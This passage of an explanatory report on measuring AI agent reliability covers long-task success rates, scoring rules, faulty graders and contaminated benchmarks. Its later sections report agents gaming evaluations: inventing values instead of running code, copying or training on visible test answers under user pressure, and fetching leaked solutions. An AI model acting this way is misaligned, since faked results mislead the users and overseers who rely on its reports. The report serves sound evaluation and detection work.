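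METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the very similar trends at 50% and 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. Hamilton's analysis partly supports both. His $k$ hardly changed as models improved, and if it stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. But the 99% horizon would still be a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon, so models could improve quickly and still be unreliable on long tasks.

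### Success by task length in *Beyond pass@1*

METR's curve summarizes each agent's results in two numbers. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead sorts 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time and reports success in each group. Each group has 33 tasks in software engineering, 33 in web research and 33 in document processing. The researchers ran ten open models on each task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 runs were completed. The models include DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, so the scores describe an older generation of models.

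The table gives the average success rate over the three runs for five of the models in the simpler harness, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 83% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 41% | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 48% | 22% | 31% |
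| All ten models | 76% | 60% | 51% | 53% |

The models' ranking on short tasks didn't predict their ranking on long ones. Qwen3 30B was 4 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks and 19 points behind on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air was close to the leaders on short tasks but fell well behind them on longer ones.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the average on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take people equally long. An agent can process a large spreadsheet with one short program, even if a person would need a long time to read it.

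Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than compounding predicts, but this depends on their assumption that tasks in the 30–120 minute group have four times as many steps as the shortest tasks. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest tasks in the table they used for this comparison, so they predict 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the longer group, and it solved only 22.2%. However, the longer tasks take a human at least six times as long, and a constant hazard over that time would give at most 19%, less than Qwen3 achieved. For DeepSeek V3, the same calculation predicts under 18% on tasks of two hours or more, but it solved 82%. Success therefore falls much more slowly with human time than Ord's original model implies, which agrees with Hamilton's finding.

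Success rates would fall faster than compounding alone implies only if steps became riskier as the work went on. The explanation offered for the supposedly faster decline is instead that errors cluster, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. That can happen, but for the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more tasks with none.

The study defines its main reliability curve as pass^k by task length, but its tables report only average pass@1 and partial credit. These averages limit DeepSeek V3's pass^3 to between 80% and 93% on the shortest tasks and between 55% and 82% on the longest. Because these ranges overlap slightly, the averages can't establish that the model's reliability across repeated runs fell on longer tasks, although it probably did.

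The study also divides the variance in success on the longer tasks by the variance on the shorter ones. The best models have the highest ratios, about 2.4 to 2.6, which Khanal and colleagues call a signature of capability. But the ratios mostly follow from the models' average success rates, because pass/fail results vary most when the average is 50%. A model that drops from 93% to 83% must therefore show more variance on the longer tasks, and one that drops from 18% to 5% must show less. For Qwen3 32B, the average success rates alone give a ratio of 1.26, the same as the study's figure.

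The study also reports "meltdowns" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs, compared with none for most of the weaker models. Its detector checks the last five tool calls and triggers when they are varied enough, which in practice requires at least four different tools. An agent that is working properly might easily trigger it while reading, editing and testing a file, whereas one stuck repeating the same call would score zero. The result therefore reflects which models use many tools more than which ones break down.

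Limits in the harness may also have made long tasks harder. Khanal and colleagues stopped a run once it had used 120,000 input tokens or repeated the same call three times within six steps. The second harness let the agent save notes and sent them back at every step. The notes didn't clearly help any model on tasks over 30 minutes, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14. Because the notes counted toward the input limit each time the harness sent them, these results are weak evidence against giving agents a memory in general.

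Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on the longest tasks to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. But if a task were split into four pieces, each with a 93% chance of success, all four would succeed only 75% of the time. Splitting helps if something checks each piece and allows another attempt. With a perfect check and one retry per piece, all four would succeed 98% of the time.

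### Runs that split early

On long tasks, repeated runs of one agent can earn very different scores. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a SaaS-Bench task about a workplace grievance, resetting the software to the same state each time. The runs earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. The 19-point run finished the work in the personnel system, recorded both expenses and created three follow-up tasks, then failed only the part in a ticketing program.

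Other models split in a similar way on the expense task. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10% in its three runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%, 10% and 70%. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% every time. Qwen's best run equalled the only run of Claude Opus 4.6, so a table of best scores would show a tie and omit Qwen's 10% run.

Shi and colleagues trace these gaps to early choices, such as which application to open first, how to read an unclear field, or whether to retry a failed action. An agent that uses 50 steps on an unproductive approach may have too few left to finish. They based this explanation on reading selected runs. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from just before and just after a suspected turning point and compare the success rates.

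Every model on SaaS-Bench passed fewer of the late checkpoints than of the early ones. Late checkpoints often depend on earlier work, so one early mistake can cause much of this drop, though agents may also lose their way as a task goes on. Average scores fell from about 53% on tasks with the shortest runs to under 20% on those with the longest. Shi and colleagues measured length by the number of actions Opus 4.6 took, so some runs may have been long because the model was struggling. Longer tasks also tended to involve more applications and checkpoints, so length alone may explain only part of the decline.

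Early mistakes have even longer to accumulate when an agent runs a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each of these jobs is simple, but one run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that early test, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

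Every model in the study had runs that went off course. Some agents misread a delivery schedule, assumed that goods had arrived and never recovered. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause. These results are from early 2025 and may not describe current models. They still show why average profit is a poor guide to how a single long job will go, since the owner of one machine gets only one of those runs.

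### Why long tasks get the fewest repeats

Reliability is hardest to measure on long tasks, where it matters most, because longer runs cost more to repeat. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run, using inexpensive models and a limit of 120,000 input tokens. A Vending-Bench run could use more than 160 times that many tokens. Shi and colleagues report results over three attempts for only four of their 14 models.

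Time is a constraint as well as money. METR runs each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per agent. In theory these should take roughly a day, but in practice they take at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs. A fault in the tenth hour of a run can also waste the nine hours of work before it.

Long runs are also more likely to be missing from the results. In a trial before their main study, Khanal and colleagues used free endpoints with daily limits. Three models reached the limit after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%. The researchers switched to paid endpoints and recommend that benchmarks publish the share of planned runs that finished without such a fault.

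The tasks themselves are also expensive, because timing a 16-hour task takes a professional two working days per attempt, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its average. This helps explain why its earlier set had so few tasks over eight hours, and running those few repeatedly doesn't make up for the lack of others.

A long run often yields little information for its cost. A grader that checks only the finished work returns the same zero whether the agent went wrong in the first minute or the last. SaaS-Bench's checkpoints show which parts of the work are missing, but they also check only the final state. In one run, they could show that the Arcturus Digital customer didn't exist, but only the record of the run showed that the agent had created the wrong customer at step 259 and kept using it for the rest of the accounting work.

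## How a finished run becomes a score

Once a grader has scored each run, the scoreboard's operator applies a *reporting rule*, the procedure that turns a set of graded runs into a published figure. The rule covers how to count runs that crashed, ran out of time or produced no answer. Two boards with different rules could publish different figures from identical runs.

### What the grader reads

In the flight-delay study, the researchers scored each program by running it on hidden flights, which is close to what the task asked for. Other graders use less information. τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, often grades an agent by comparing the final database with the one a reference solution produces. On some airline tasks the correct response is to change nothing, so an agent that does no work leaves the same database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports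 that empty attempts got full marks on 23 airline tasks.

A grader that compares the agent's actions with an expected list can catch an agent that did nothing, but it may also fail one that reached the right result by another route. A language model used as the grader can accept more variety, but its verdicts are less predictable. In MCP-Atlas, a model checks each answer against a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same input twice at temperature zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, yet on 100 tasks it failed numbers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed numbers that were 6% off.

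### Crashes, timeouts and missing answers

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, passes 60, fails 30 and crashes on 10. It scores 60% if the operator counts crashes as failures, or 67% (60 out of 90) if the operator leaves them out. This choice can also change which of two agents scores higher.

| | Passed | Failed | Crashed | Crashes count as failures | Crashes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
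| Agent A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 67% |
| Agent B | 63 | 35 | 2 | 63% | 64% |

The fairer rule depends on why the runs crashed. If the endpoint was down, the crash reveals little about the agent. If the agent started a program that used up all the memory, a customer would have had the same problem, so the crash should count as a failure. Leaving out crashes raises scores most on long tasks, for the same reason that missing long runs inflated them in Khanal and colleagues' trial. The operator can also rerun the crashed tasks, but rerunning ordinary failures as well would give the agent a second chance, making the score closer to pass@2 than pass@1.

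If a board publishes the number of crashes, readers can calculate the score with crashed runs counted as failures or left out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) looked for such numbers in the code of 50 popular repositories for testing or training language models and agents. None showed, beside the headline score, how many runs had failed to finish, hit an error or been skipped. At best, that information was in a log.

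The repositories also handled the same event differently. WebArena, a test of web browsing, skipped tasks that crashed and averaged the rest, while the coding tool aider counted crashed tasks as failures. When a model grader's verdict was unreadable, FastChat left it out of the average and promptfoo gave it a zero. By reading the code without running it, Masters and colleagues traced what four programs would do if the tests for one SWE-bench task timed out. The official grader would record a failure. Two harnesses, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, would leave the task out of their submission, which shrinks the total by one. A training library called verifiers might retry the task and record a pass.

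Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category rather than at random, and many are for training models, not ranking them. The audit therefore describes widely used software rather than individual scoreboards, which may still publish their failures separately.

Timeouts are harder to classify than crashes, because the agent might have succeeded with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own harness. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. The standard score therefore partly measured speed, which matters to someone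 with a deadline but not to someone who leaves an agent working overnight.

### Partial credit and averages

Many long tasks have parts that an agent can complete separately. Suppose every task has ten equally weighted checkpoints. One agent passes eight on every task, while another passes all ten on half the tasks and none on the rest. With partial credit, the first agent scores 80% and the second 50%. If only finished tasks count, the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%.

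Partial credit gives more information about a long run and can show progress on tasks that no agent finishes. But awarding it assumes that an unfinished job is worth something. Eight correct chapters of a ten-chapter manual are useful, while a payment system with eight of its ten safeguards may be worse than no system at all. The task's author also has to judge how much weight each part gets. SaaS-Bench avoids choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring by publishing both figures.

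The operator then has to choose how to average the tasks. Suppose a scoreboard has 90 coding tasks and 10 legal ones, and an agent solves 80% of the coding tasks and 20% of the legal ones. The agent scores 74% if every task counts equally and 50% if the two fields count equally. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly, weights its five categories at 10%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 40%.

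AgentBench tests agents in eight environments and weights each environment's score by the reciprocal of the tested models' average score there. Environments where most models did badly therefore get more weight, and an agent's overall score depends partly on which other models the researchers tested when they set the weights.

Missing runs can unintentionally change how much each task counts toward the score. If an operator pools all the finished runs, a task with five counts five times as much as a task with one. Averaging within each task first prevents this.

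### The same output under different rules

Masters and colleagues also collected 37 cases in which different rules or measuring conventions can change a reported result. Twenty-two concern task success, 9 costs or token counts, and 6 timing. In one case, two tools reported 260,421 and 130,213 input tokens for the same request because one counted cached text twice.

The list is weaker evidence about success rates than its length suggests. The researchers classify only five of the 37 cases as comparing the same output, and four of those are about tokens or costs. The fifth compares submissions from two different harnesses, so its outputs differed. Many of the other cases involve different prompts, which can change a model's answer as well as how a grader scores it.

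A second experiment gives better evidence. Masters and colleagues scored saved outputs from public archives under more than one rule, without rerunning any model.

| Benchmark | What they varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | How the software runs or extracts answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | How the software runs or extracts answers | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a model as the grader | 4.2 points |
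| SWE-bench Verified | Missing fixes counted as failures or left out | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
| τ-bench | Grading the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench, data science contests | Passing for beating the median or only for a gold medal | 20.9 points |

The SWE-bench comparison is a real version of the crash example. Two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, both used the same version of GPT-4o on 500 tasks. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of them and Agentless for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing fixes counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded, so the scoring rule explains only a small part of the gap.

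On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the result doesn't help in choosing a model now, but grading rules can affect newer models in the same way.

The largest effect was on MLE-bench, where the same contest entries had a pass rate of 34.2% when an entry only had to beat the median and 13.3% when it had to win gold. Both figures are valid, but "passed 34% of contests" means little without the threshold. The effects were larger on agent tasks than on simple question sets, probably because a grader has more to choose from in an agent's work. But the scoring rules compared on agent tasks also differed more from each other, so the table doesn't measure how much an ordinary difference in scoring between two boards would matter.

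### Faulty tasks and graders

A clear reporting rule can't make a score valid if the task itself contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Such errors are easy to miss because each part of a task may look fine on its own.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one task's instructions specified a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used a different file, sampled at 100 hertz. Another task required a list of drugs written as SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checked for the drugs' names. An agent that followed the instructions would fail. Both tasks had passed several rounds of expert review.

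In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found these mistakes with BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model the task text, reference solution, grader and set-up files together and asks it to look for contradictions. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. For a more independent test, Tu and colleagues ran five models on 50 biology tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, where experts had separately found 24 problems. The models together found 20 of them, and the best single model found 13. The whole audit cost under $15.

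The models also produced 383 findings, including duplicates and many that matched nothing on the experts' list. Some of the extra findings looked real, so someone still has to separate those from the false alarms. In one task, all five models noticed something the experts had missed: the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned.

Similar audits now cover much of the field. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. The share was 20.6% for agent tasks and 14.1% for coding. When they reviewed 56 of the major findings by hand, 73% were right and 91% were at least partly right. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be lower, although the audit also misses some faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, it found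 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had identified.

Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. The increase could mean that faulty tasks were making good agents fail, but removing tasks that are merely difficult would also raise scores.

In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues made solutions they knew to be right or wrong and ran the official graders on them.

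| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed grader fault |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 57 of 146 |
| DeepSWE, software changes | 36 of 106 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 33 |

The researchers couldn't test the graders for half of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks because they couldn't get the reference solutions to build, run and pass on their own machines. On DeepSWE, the faulty graders gave full marks to the reference solution even after the researchers removed one block of its changes. One Agents' Last Exam task requires the agent to sort and total customer transactions, and its grader gave full marks to an answer that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another grader accepted random numbers in place of survival times.

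Most of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found in Agents' Last Exam made its graders too lenient. However, they found these faults using artificial solutions, and real agents may rarely submit anything like them. Finding out how many published passes are wrong requires re-grading the agents' saved work.

Graders can be too strict as well. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people checked 104 of them. The agent had in fact succeeded in 10.7% of the 150 runs. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

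At that 10.7% rate, an agent that scored 40 out of 100 would have about six successes wrongly counted among its 60 failures. The rate ranged from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to five of 23 on another. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any recorded passes, so their figures can't show whether the agents' overall scores were too low or too high.

### What repairs do to a ranking

Such faults can affect many tasks, even on a prominent board. Buchanan and colleagues used user reports, automated audits and human review to find problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 16 of them, the grader didn't match the instructions. For example, one grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Twelve tasks had broken since release because something outside them, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Eight had problems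 with their computing environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one problem.

The repaired tasks became version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and individual scores moved by up to 12 points. Pass rates on five repaired tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the new graders accepted valid solutions that the old ones rejected. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version, perhaps partly because some repairs made the graders stricter. Adding a fixed number of points to old scores therefore wouldn't make them comparable with new ones.

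The order of the agents changed much less. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Some of that movement is probably run-to-run variation, since the agents redid the tasks for each version. Faulty tasks therefore seem to affect a score like "solves 60% of tasks" more than a broad ranking, though three places is a lot near the top of a table. Maintainers who repair a board's tasks should number each version and keep the scores from different versions separate.

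### What benchmark papers disclose

Papers that introduce benchmarks often don't describe these choices. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored twelve well-known papers on how fully they described the benchmark version and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failure. Each item earned 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question or programming sets averaged 0.66.

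None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens, how much money or how much time it took to run the models. None specified its computing environment precisely enough for a reader to be sure of reproducing it. The harness applies only to agents, but excluding it from the scoring wouldn't close the gap, because the agent papers would then average 0.36.

In this pilot study, one person scored each paper once, and some scores were borderline. The papers are the original descriptions of benchmarks such as SWE-bench and WebArena, so they don't show what current scoreboards publish. HAL, for instance, now lists costs beside accuracy.

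Only one of the eight, the AgentBench paper, gave full counts of why runs failed. Its categories include invalid actions and reaching the turn limit, but not crashes in the surrounding software. In the version of AgentBench's code that Masters and colleagues examined in April 2026, the accuracy calculation excludes runs with a recorded error.

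## Scores gained by leaked answers or broken rules

A grader can work as intended and still pass a run that reveals little about the agent's ability. The correct answer may have been available to the agent in a stray file or on a public website. The agent may have passed without doing the work, for instance by entering a plausible number instead of calculating it. Or it may have done real work in a way the rules forbid, such as training a predictor on data meant only for testing.

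Sources use different terms for these cases. Terminal-Bench reserves "cheating" for people who alter the benchmark or give their agent task-specific information, and uses "reward hacking" for a model exploiting a loophole. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also applies "cheating" to the agents' behaviour. In their flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe only what the delivered code did and make no claim about intent.

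### When the answer is within reach

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's run records for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, where agents browse the web to answer questions, they found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer. The answer was either in a research paper or in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. In two of the three cases they describe, the agent carried on with the task without using the answer.

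Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, distinguish finding answers through search during a run from the older problem of test questions ending up in a model's training data. A search can turn up an answer even if the model finished training before the benchmark existed. According to CAISI, models did worse when Scale AI, the company behind the study, blocked their access to Hugging Face.

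Coding benchmarks have a similar problem because many of their tasks come from public projects that have since fixed the bug. The fix may be online, as it was in the runs that Liu and Han discarded, or in the project's own files if they include its later history. CAISI describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that found information about later versions of the code in those files.

Sometimes a harness gives the model test answers. The official code for τ-bench included one that showed the model worked examples before each task, and some of those examples came from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and they threw out every result from that harness. The agents had broken no rule, but nobody could tell which tasks they would have solved without the examples.

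The Princeton team found three more leaks when it audited its GAIA harness for the final version of its reliability study. Princeton explains how it closed them:

- The file with each task's input also contained the correct answer. The harness gave the model only the input, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored. The team removed the answer.
- The locations of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was part of a well-known test. The team removed the name.
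- In many runs, the agent went straight to a known online copy of the answers. The team blocked common sites that host GAIA.

The same audit fixed faults that had lowered scores, including one that made agents fail every task with an Excel file, so comparing scores from before and after the audit wouldn't show how much the leaks had raised them.

Princeton credits Adam Stein and David Brown with recent work that exposed such leaks across a variety of benchmarks. Terminal-Bench also had to act after its community reported several cases. One team changed the time limits in a submission to version 1.0, and another uploaded the tests along with its agent, which it called an accident. A third team's agent fetched solutions from the internet and copied them into its own instructions.

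Terminal-Bench announced that it would remove any submission from its 2.0 board if the team had altered the benchmark, and give a score of 0 to any run in which the model had exploited a loophole. It said an agent would review every passing run for such exploits, and it let submitters challenge the findings.

### When the agent skips the work

Kapoor and colleagues describe five runs on CORE-Bench Hard in which the agent took a shortcut instead of rerunning a paper's code. In one, the agent guessed the results from prior knowledge, and in another it put invented values into the script. In three of the five, the agent had first tried and failed to run or reproduce the code. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, an agent returned a table of zeros where the task called for a calculation. The models in these runs were from 2025 or earlier.

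How often agents cheat is hard to measure, because a grader that checks only the final answer can't detect it. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic therefore made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent could pass only by cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. Those rates probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can also pass honestly.

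### Pressure to raise a visible score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a user keeps asking for a higher score. They adapted 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from contests on the website Kaggle. The agent could see a training set and a public test set, both with the correct answers, but not a private test set. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a higher one, for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, giving 1,326 runs.

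The researchers counted a run as exploitative if, in at least one round, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut to a higher score. They found 403 such runs, or 30%, covering all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 agents. The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates it reports for each model family. GPT-5.4 made the final judgements. People who checked a sample of rounds found that it had missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two, so the true number may be higher.

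Agents copied the public answers into their predictions in about half of the exploitative rounds and trained on the answers in about half, sometimes doing both in the same round. OpenAI's models mostly copied the answers, while Anthropic's mostly trained on them. On a task about locating characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

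Stronger agents exploited the answers more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between ability and exploitation after five rounds. But Chen and colleagues tested only 13 agents from four model families, and the Llama models rarely exploited the answers, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between developers.

The team then varied the instructions, using four agents on three tasks. On average, the first exploitation came in round 20 with mild requests, round 4 with insistent ones, and round 12 with abusive language, so harsher pressure didn't always lead to earlier exploitation.

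Under the default instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. That fell to 9 of 12 when the instructions described the public answers as part of a held-out test, and to 1 of 12 when they explicitly banned using those answers for training, tuning or prediction. The ban seems to help a lot, although 12 runs per setting is a small sample. The drop also suggests that many of the 403 runs went against what the user wanted but didn't break an explicit rule.

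### The highest scores in the flight-delay study

In the second part of the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke a written data rule, though no user was pressing for a higher score. Five trained on the 2006 evaluation file and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the batch of flights they were predicting and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. None had access to the hidden flights used for the final score.

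These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report the results with and without them.

| | All 312 runs | The 302 runs that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.8293 | 0.7695 |
| Gap between the best and worst agents' averages | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Typical standard deviation between runs | 0.0133 | 0.0107 |
| Median score when keeping the best of three | 0.7499 | 0.7493 |

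The agents' averages barely changed. The largest change was a drop of 0.0048 for the harness Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. That moved it from just ahead of OpenCode on the same model to just behind, though neither gap is large enough to rank one above the other.

Broken rules are a bigger problem for anyone who picks the top run, because the more runs they search, the more likely the winner is to have broken a rule. Only 3% of the 312 runs broke a rule, but all of the top seven did. If someone draws ten runs at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the ten will include at least one of those seven 21% of the time, so the winner will have broken a rule at least that often. With 100 runs, the chance is over 90%.

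The same applies to anyone who copies the best entry from a large scoreboard, if rule-breaking raises scores there too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore advise checking every run against the rules and ranking only those that pass.

A short trial can miss rule violations. Hermes broke a rule in five of its 52 runs with GLM-5.3 Flash, so a team that ran it three times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no violation.

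Some of the extra score was real. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the programs on flights from 2007, those that had trained on the evaluation file were still well ahead, probably because the newer data had made them better predictors. An airline might be glad to use such a program, but would need fresh data to check it, because a program's score on a file it has trained on is not a fair measure. The agent had also used data that its rivals had left out because they followed the rules.

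A few such runs can distort a model's average score. In 2025, METR, which produces the time-horizon estimates, found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that counting those attempts would have put o3's score well above that of human experts.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to keep the answers and tests where the agent can't access them. Vals AI, which runs public benchmarks, does this for a programming-contest test by withholding the test data and grading script until the attempt is over and blocking the public internet. The agent can test its program on sample cases or on tests it writes itself, but it gets no score during the attempt. Human contestants do, so the agent's conditions are harder in this respect.

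Hidden tests may matter more as tasks get longer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite the SpecBench study, which found that the gap between visible and hidden test results on long coding tasks grew with task size.

If agents need feedback, an operator can put the correct answers behind a *scoring interface*, which accepts predictions and returns only a score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that agents could not then train on the evaluation answers. To catch programs that use other flights in the batch to predict one flight, they suggest changing the other flights and checking whether the prediction changes. An agent could still tune its program to the interface by trial and error, so the final score should come from data that the interface never uses.

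Blocking specific websites only stops agents from looking up answers on sites the operator knows about. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, took a stricter approach when it reran two public benchmarks. It removed each project's history and blocked all network access except downloads of software packages. Such limits also take away resources that an agent would have in real work, which is why Cursor prefers tests based on private code. Cursor has an interest in the question because it runs such a test, CursorBench.

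Closing one loophole may expose another. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes how the company removed the project history that its agent had searched for solutions. Reviewers then found more shortcuts, and Poolside concluded that repairing benchmarks could not stop all of them. It argues that agents also need clear instructions and training about what counts as cheating. The explicit ban in Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the point about instructions. The flight-delay rules also stated what each file was for but included no explicit ban, and a few runs still broke them.

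CAISI recommends closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly, but warns that no single fix suits every benchmark. Publishing run records makes a benchmark more open, but the records may contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues encrypt HAL's records to keep automated programs from collecting them, and provide a tool that any reader can use to decrypt them.

Operators also need a way to find the violations that get through. A simple check is to flag any run that does much better on visible data than on hidden data. On the flight-delay runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that this check would have rejected two runs that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on the evaluation answers. They instead searched every delivered program for the two kinds of violation and read each suspicious case. They cleared seven cases, one of which was borderline. But a search like this can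 miss a kind of violation that nobody thought to look for. CAISI also warns that its reviews of run records may have missed some cases.

### How to count these runs

Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes 50 within the rules, passes 20 by breaking them and fails 30. Its score depends on how the operator counts the 20 passes that broke the rules.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70% |
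| Leave them out | 62.5% (50 of 80) |
| Count them as failures | 50% |

Leaving these runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is probably too generous, because agents often take shortcuts after an honest attempt has failed, as in the CORE-Bench examples. In a small pilot by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 also often made several ordinary attempts before it exploited the answers. Leaving such runs out would therefore remove many of the tasks the agent found hardest.

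If the agent broke a clear rule or faked the result, it makes more sense to count the run as a failure, because the user asked for work done under certain rules and didn't get it. Terminal-Bench does this when a model exploits a loophole. As with crashes, the operator should also publish the number of such runs.

Leaks caused by the operator or the harness are different, because the agent might have solved the task anyway. The operator should ideally fix the leak and rerun the tasks. If that costs too much, the operator should withdraw the affected results, as Kapoor and colleagues did with the τ-bench harness. An agent that finds an answer online but doesn't use it should keep its pass, though only the run record can show this.

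Counting a rule-breaking run as zero works badly when scores are on a scale. In the flight-delay study, random guessing scores 0.5, so a few zeros would lower an average far more than any real difference between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead report the share of runs that followed the rules alongside the average quality of those runs. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes followed the rules in 90% of its runs and averaged 0.7379, while Pi followed them in all 52 and averaged 0.7361. Hermes's five violations are only weak evidence that Pi is more dependable, but a single average would have hidden the difference.

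## What a run record holds and what replaying it means

An operator can catch a copied answer or an invented result only if someone saved what the agent did. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, saves this automatically, and *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields it saves. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for restarting long runs partway through, lists what to save for each model call and tool call. Together, the two lists describe a fairly complete run record.

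| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | The statement of work, its version, the input files and the correct answer |
| Agent | The model's name, the endpoint's address, the settings, and the versions of the harness and its software packages |
| Limits | The caps on time, tokens, steps and cost, and which of them ended the run, if any |
| Model calls | The messages and tool descriptions sent, the response and the tokens used |
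| Tool calls | The tool's name, its inputs, what it returned and any error |
| Results | The files the agent left and the final state of its environment |
| Timing | When the run started and ended, and how much of that time it spent working |
| Grading | The grader and its settings, the score and any later correction |

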